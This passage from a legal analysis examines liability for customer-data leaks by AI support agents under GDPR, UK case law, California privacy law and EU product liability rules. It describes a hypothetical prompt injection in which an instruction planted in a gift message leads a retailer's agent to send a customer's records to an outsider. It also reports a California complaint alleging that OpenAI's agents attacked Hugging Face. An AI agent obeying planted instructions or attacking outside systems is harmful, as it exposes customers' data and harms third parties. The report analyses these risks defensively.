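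The case is very different from Ms Reid's. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards for its experiments, and its agents then attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The complaint doesn't attribute the attack to text planted by an outsider. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular customer. The state is seeking court orders and civil penalties, whereas Ms Reid wants her £600 back.

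The two cases do share an argument about foreseeability. In its complaint, the state rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Ms Reid could similarly argue that her loss resulted from the retailer's decision to give broad access to the customer table to a model that outsiders can mislead. If the California court accepts the state's argument, an American claimant in her position could cite its reasoning on foreseeability, but would still have to prove a duty of care and a recoverable loss.

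## Claims under data protection and product liability statutes

Ms Reid, the customer who lost £600 after the retailer's agent leaked her details, has a better claim under data protection law than in negligence. The statute already imposes a duty on the retailer and allows compensation for financial loss and distress. It also makes the retailer prove that its security was good enough, whereas in negligence she would have to prove that the retailer was careless.

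The data protection statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and its rules on security and compensation are essentially the same.

### The security duty and the right to compensation

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its customers' records. A platform vendor that runs the agent for the retailer is normally a processor.

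Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The appropriate level depends on the available technology, the cost, the kind of data and its use, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article's examples include encryption and regular testing of security measures, so a retailer that never tested its agent with simulated attacks would have an obvious weakness in its legal defence.

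Under Article 82, anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement can claim compensation. Ms Reid's £600 is material damage, and her worry about who has her address may be non-material damage. She doesn't need a contract with the company she sues, so she could also claim against the vendor.

### An outside attack is not an excuse in itself

The leading decision on cyberattacks is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, several hundred of whom sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her.

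A Bulgarian court dismissed a woman's claim against an agency over leaked data, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. The appeal court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. Otherwise, the right to compensation would be much less useful to people whose data had leaked, since they rarely know how a company protects its systems.

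The ruling also protects careful companies. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce the risk of a breach, not eliminate it. The same reasoning should apply to prompt injection.

A national court first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences, then decides whether the security measures were appropriate to those risks. It has to examine how the measures worked in practice, so a written policy of least privilege would not help a retailer whose agent could read every record. An expert's report can help, but the court can't treat one as always necessary or as conclusive.

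The agency had also argued that it was not liable because outsiders had carried out the attack. Under Article 82, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. It can't prove this if its own breach of the GDPR made the theft possible, but it can if the breach had nothing to do with the damage. For example, a retailer's failure to encrypt an old backup would be irrelevant if the agent leaked the records from the live database.

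The Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can count as damage even if nobody has yet misused the data. The national court must check that the fear is well founded in the claimant's circumstances.

### A shared account compared with a per-customer view

Suppose an injection succeeds against two versions of the retailer's agent. The version using a shared account leaks 40,000 records, while the version using the per-customer view leaks one, the record of the customer whose gift message contained the planted instruction.

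| What the court would examine | Shared account | Per-customer view |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | One misled session could expose 200,000 customers | One misled session could expose one customer |
| Measures | Instructions and filters, but no limit on which customers' rows the agent could read | A database limit that held after the model failed |
| Evidence | The retailer has to explain why a single ticket required such wide access | Permission tests and query logs show that the limit worked |
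| Likely result | Liable to customers who prove damage | A good chance of a defence |

The first retailer would struggle to justify not spending £30,000 on the permissions redesign in the earlier example.

The second retailer's defence isn't certain to succeed. Although the view protected everyone else, a court might decide that the retailer should have left the gift message out of it, since doing so would have cost almost nothing.

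Customers may also be able to argue that the retailer handled their data unlawfully as well as insecurely, though this argument is untested for AI agents. In the Bulgarian case, attackers broke in and took the data, whereas the retailer's own software sent Ms Reid's address to a stranger. The claimants in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), an English Court of Appeal case about pension statements posted to old addresses, alleged both unlawful and insecure handling. If Ms Reid did the same, proof of appropriate security might not be a complete defence. The retailer might also have to prove that it was in no way responsible for what its agent sent.

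### Paying the whole claim and recovering a share

If a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, Article 82 makes each liable to the customer for all of it. Whichever pays can then recover the other's share. Ms Reid therefore does not have to work out whether the retailer's permissions or the vendor's software contributed more to the leak.

As a processor, the vendor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as those in Article 32, or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. It might well be liable if its link filter failed because of poor security testing, but it might owe nothing if its software worked properly and the customer gave the agent too much access.

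Suppose customers win £1 million, and a court holds the retailer 70% responsible and the vendor 30%.

| What happens | Retailer's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer pays and recovers £300,000 | £700,000 | £300,000 |
| The vendor pays and recovers £700,000 | £700,000 | £300,000 |
| The retailer pays, but a £120,000 cap limits its recovery | £880,000 | £120,000 |
| The retailer pays, but the vendor is insolvent | £1,000,000 | £0 |

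The third row applies only if the liability cap in their contract covers this kind of recovery, which the retailer would probably dispute. The cap can't reduce what customers claim from either company, so the vendor could still have to pay £1 million if customers sued it directly.

The companies may also disagree about their roles. In *Farley*, the officers sued Paymaster as a controller, but Paymaster said it was only a processor for Sussex Police. The point was still in dispute six years after the breach. The retailer's contract should state each company's role, although a court will also consider who actually made decisions about the data.

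### What British customers have to prove

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd tried to sue on behalf of more than four million iPhone users over Google's alleged tracking of their browsing. He sought the same minimum sum for each person's "loss of control" over their data, without evidence about any individual. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. As the Court of Appeal later explained, each person had to prove that the unlawful use of their data had caused them material loss or distress.

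*Lloyd* concerned the Data Protection Act 1998, and the Supreme Court expressly left the GDPR out of its analysis, but the *Farley* claimants dropped their claim for loss of control anyway. EU customers may have stronger claims, because the Court of Justice said that EU lawmakers intended "damage" to include the mere loss of control over data.

The claims in *Farley* arose in August 2019, when Paymaster posted the pension statements of more than 750 police officers to out-of-date addresses. The statements contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. The High Court struck out all but 14 of the claims because the other officers couldn't show that anyone had opened their envelopes. The 432 officers who appealed argued that fear of misuse was enough to support a claim.

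The Court of Appeal agreed that the claimants didn't have to prove disclosure, since the GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data. It also rejected Paymaster's argument that the harm must reach a minimum level of seriousness. EU rulings made since the end of 2020 don't bind British courts, but the judges saw no good reason to interpret the same words differently.

The judges required each officer's fear to be objectively reasonable, given what the officer knew or should have known at the time. An officer needs specific reasons to fear both that someone would open the envelope and that the reader would misuse its contents. The judges thought both events generally unlikely. Most people don't open a stranger's confidential post, and only 37 officers had accepted an offer of free fraud protection. The judges sent the claims back for individual assessment.

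The retailer's customers would have a stronger case than most of those officers. The outsider planted an instruction in order to obtain their records, so there is little doubt that someone received the data and meant to use it. Ms Reid can also point to the call about her sofa as evidence of actual misuse.

Some customers' records may have entered the agent's prompt but never left the retailer. Their position is closer to that of a German shopper in another EU case, which the Court of Appeal discussed. A shop mistakenly gave his purchase and personal documents to another customer, but recovered them within half an hour, before the other customer noticed. The EU court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not damage. To rely on that reasoning, the retailer would need logs showing which records the agent read and which it sent.

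Customers might also be annoyed by the retailer's apology or its delay in telling them. The Court of Appeal suggested that such brief irritation may not count as damage.

Small individual awards can add up to a large total. By the High Court hearing, the officers who had not alleged personal injury were seeking £1,250 each. In an earlier case, *Driver v Crown Prosecution Service* (2022), a judge awarded £250 for a "very modest degree of distress". At £250 each, successful claims by a tenth of the retailer's 40,000 affected customers would cost £1 million, the figure in the earlier example, and claims by all of them would cost £10 million. But after *Lloyd*, each customer would have to prove damage, and many people won't go to court for £250.

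The law may soon change, because the UK Supreme Court is deciding in *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* whether claims must reach a threshold of seriousness. The judges heard the appeal on 7 and 8 October 2026, and their decision is pending. Under the existing ruling, claimants still have to prove damage, so Harris-Davison (2026) overstates the risk in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* by reporting that businesses could face a "raft" of claims from people who don't have to prove any harm. A threshold would mainly affect customers with mild distress, and would be much less of an obstacle for Ms Reid, who lost money.

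### A fine that turned on access controls

The retailer may also have to pay a fine, which goes to the government rather than to customers. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 cyberattack in which criminals stole the data of 6.6 million people. That is about £2.12 per person. The regulator had proposed £45 million.

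The attack began with a malicious file on one employee's computer. Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into levels with different access, so the attacker could gain higher privileges and move through the network. Capita had received warnings about this weakness at least three times. Its security system raised an alert within ten minutes, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against a target of one hour.

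An account with too much access made the damage worse, as it would at the retailer, although the case did not involve an AI agent. The regulator imposed £6 million of the £14 million on a subsidiary that runs pension schemes for other organisations, which shows that it may fine a supplier as well as its client. A retailer that knew its agent could read every record and did nothing would be in a similar position to Capita after those warnings.

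### California's fixed sums per customer

Section 1798.150 of the California Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets residents claim a fixed range of damages without proving how much they lost. Having to prove this is one of the largest obstacles for British claimants. Californians can claim if a business failed to maintain reasonable security and, as a result, someone accessed and took certain personal information or the business disclosed it without authority.

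The California Consumer Privacy Act originally set statutory damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. California adjusts the range for inflation every second January, and it has been $107 to $799 since January 2025. A consumer who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead.

| Californians with qualifying records in the leak | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $107 | $799 |
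| 40 | $4,280 | $31,960 |
| 40,000 | $4.28 million | $31.96 million |
| 200,000 | $21.4 million | $159.8 million |

These totals are realistic only if the claimants can sue together. American class actions often allow this, because one person can represent everyone in a similar position who doesn't opt out. The court chooses a figure within the range based on factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and the company's assets.

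The law would not cover the leak of Ms Reid's name, address and orders, even if she lived in California. It covers a name combined with sensitive information, such as a social security number, a driving licence number, medical information, or a card number with the code needed to use it. It also covers an e-mail address with a password or security answer that would give access to the account. The retailer may unknowingly hold such details, for example in a photograph of a driving licence attached to a customer's ticket. Blocking the agent's access to attachments could therefore prevent the most expensive claims.

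The information must also be unencrypted and unredacted. Encrypting the database's disks probably wouldn't help, because the database decrypts the records before it returns them to the agent. Masking would help if the agent never received the full number.

The law applies to businesses above a certain size, including those with yearly revenue over $26.625 million, so a small retailer may be exempt. Before claiming the fixed sums, a consumer must give the business 30 days to cure the violation. Improving security after the leak does not count as a cure, and a retailer would probably struggle to retrieve data from an unknown attacker. In federal court, claimants must also show a concrete injury, as the *TransUnion* decision requires.

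### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law compensates people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to update their laws. The 1985 directive still covers older products, though an existing agent can count as a new product if it is substantially modified.

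The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can make it so. Several of the rules would help someone harmed by an agent:

- An outsider's attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage.
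- A warning, such as advice to check the agent's output, does not make a defective product safe.
- A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
- A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes to the injured person.

The directive doesn't cover an ordinary leak of customer records. Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Under the directive's introductory text, destruction or corruption is "distinct from data leaks", and pure economic loss and privacy infringements should not trigger liability by themselves. Disclosure leaves the original data intact, so Ms Reid has no claim under the directive for her £600 or her worry.

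| Harm to a customer | GDPR | Product liability directive |
|---|---|---|
| £600 lost to a caller who used leaked data | Yes | No |
| Well-founded fear of misuse | Yes | No |
| Medically recognised psychiatric illness | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of the only copy of family photographs | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the customer proves everything else each law requires. The last row could apply if the retailer also printed photographs and a misled agent deleted customers' uploads. Under the directive, the customer would have no material loss if the retailer restored the photographs from a backup. Business data don't qualify, so the deletion of a company database, as at PocketOS, would normally fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover its own £1.35 million from the vendor.

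The platform vendor would usually be the manufacturer, and the model provider could be liable for a defective component. But a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A retailer that built its own agent could therefore be liable if the agent destroyed customers' personal files, no matter how carefully the retailer had tested it. Giving the agent read-only access would reduce that risk at little cost.

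A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection because the risk is so well known. The manufacturer would do better to argue that its agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

### Pure software under British law

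Britain's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally doesn't cover software sold by itself. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a smart fridge. The Act may apply to AI built into the fridge, but probably not to a standalone AI system. The Act treats electricity as a product, but the Taskforce says AI doesn't count as electricity just because electrical processes carry its output.

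The retailer's support agent is standalone software, so a British customer whose photographs it deleted would probably have no claim under the 1987 Act. This may change. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

Adding software to the definition of a product would not be enough to help Ms Reid. The 1987 Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, so Parliament would also have to add the disclosure of data to that list. The EU chose not to do that when it rewrote its rules, leaving such claims to data protection law.
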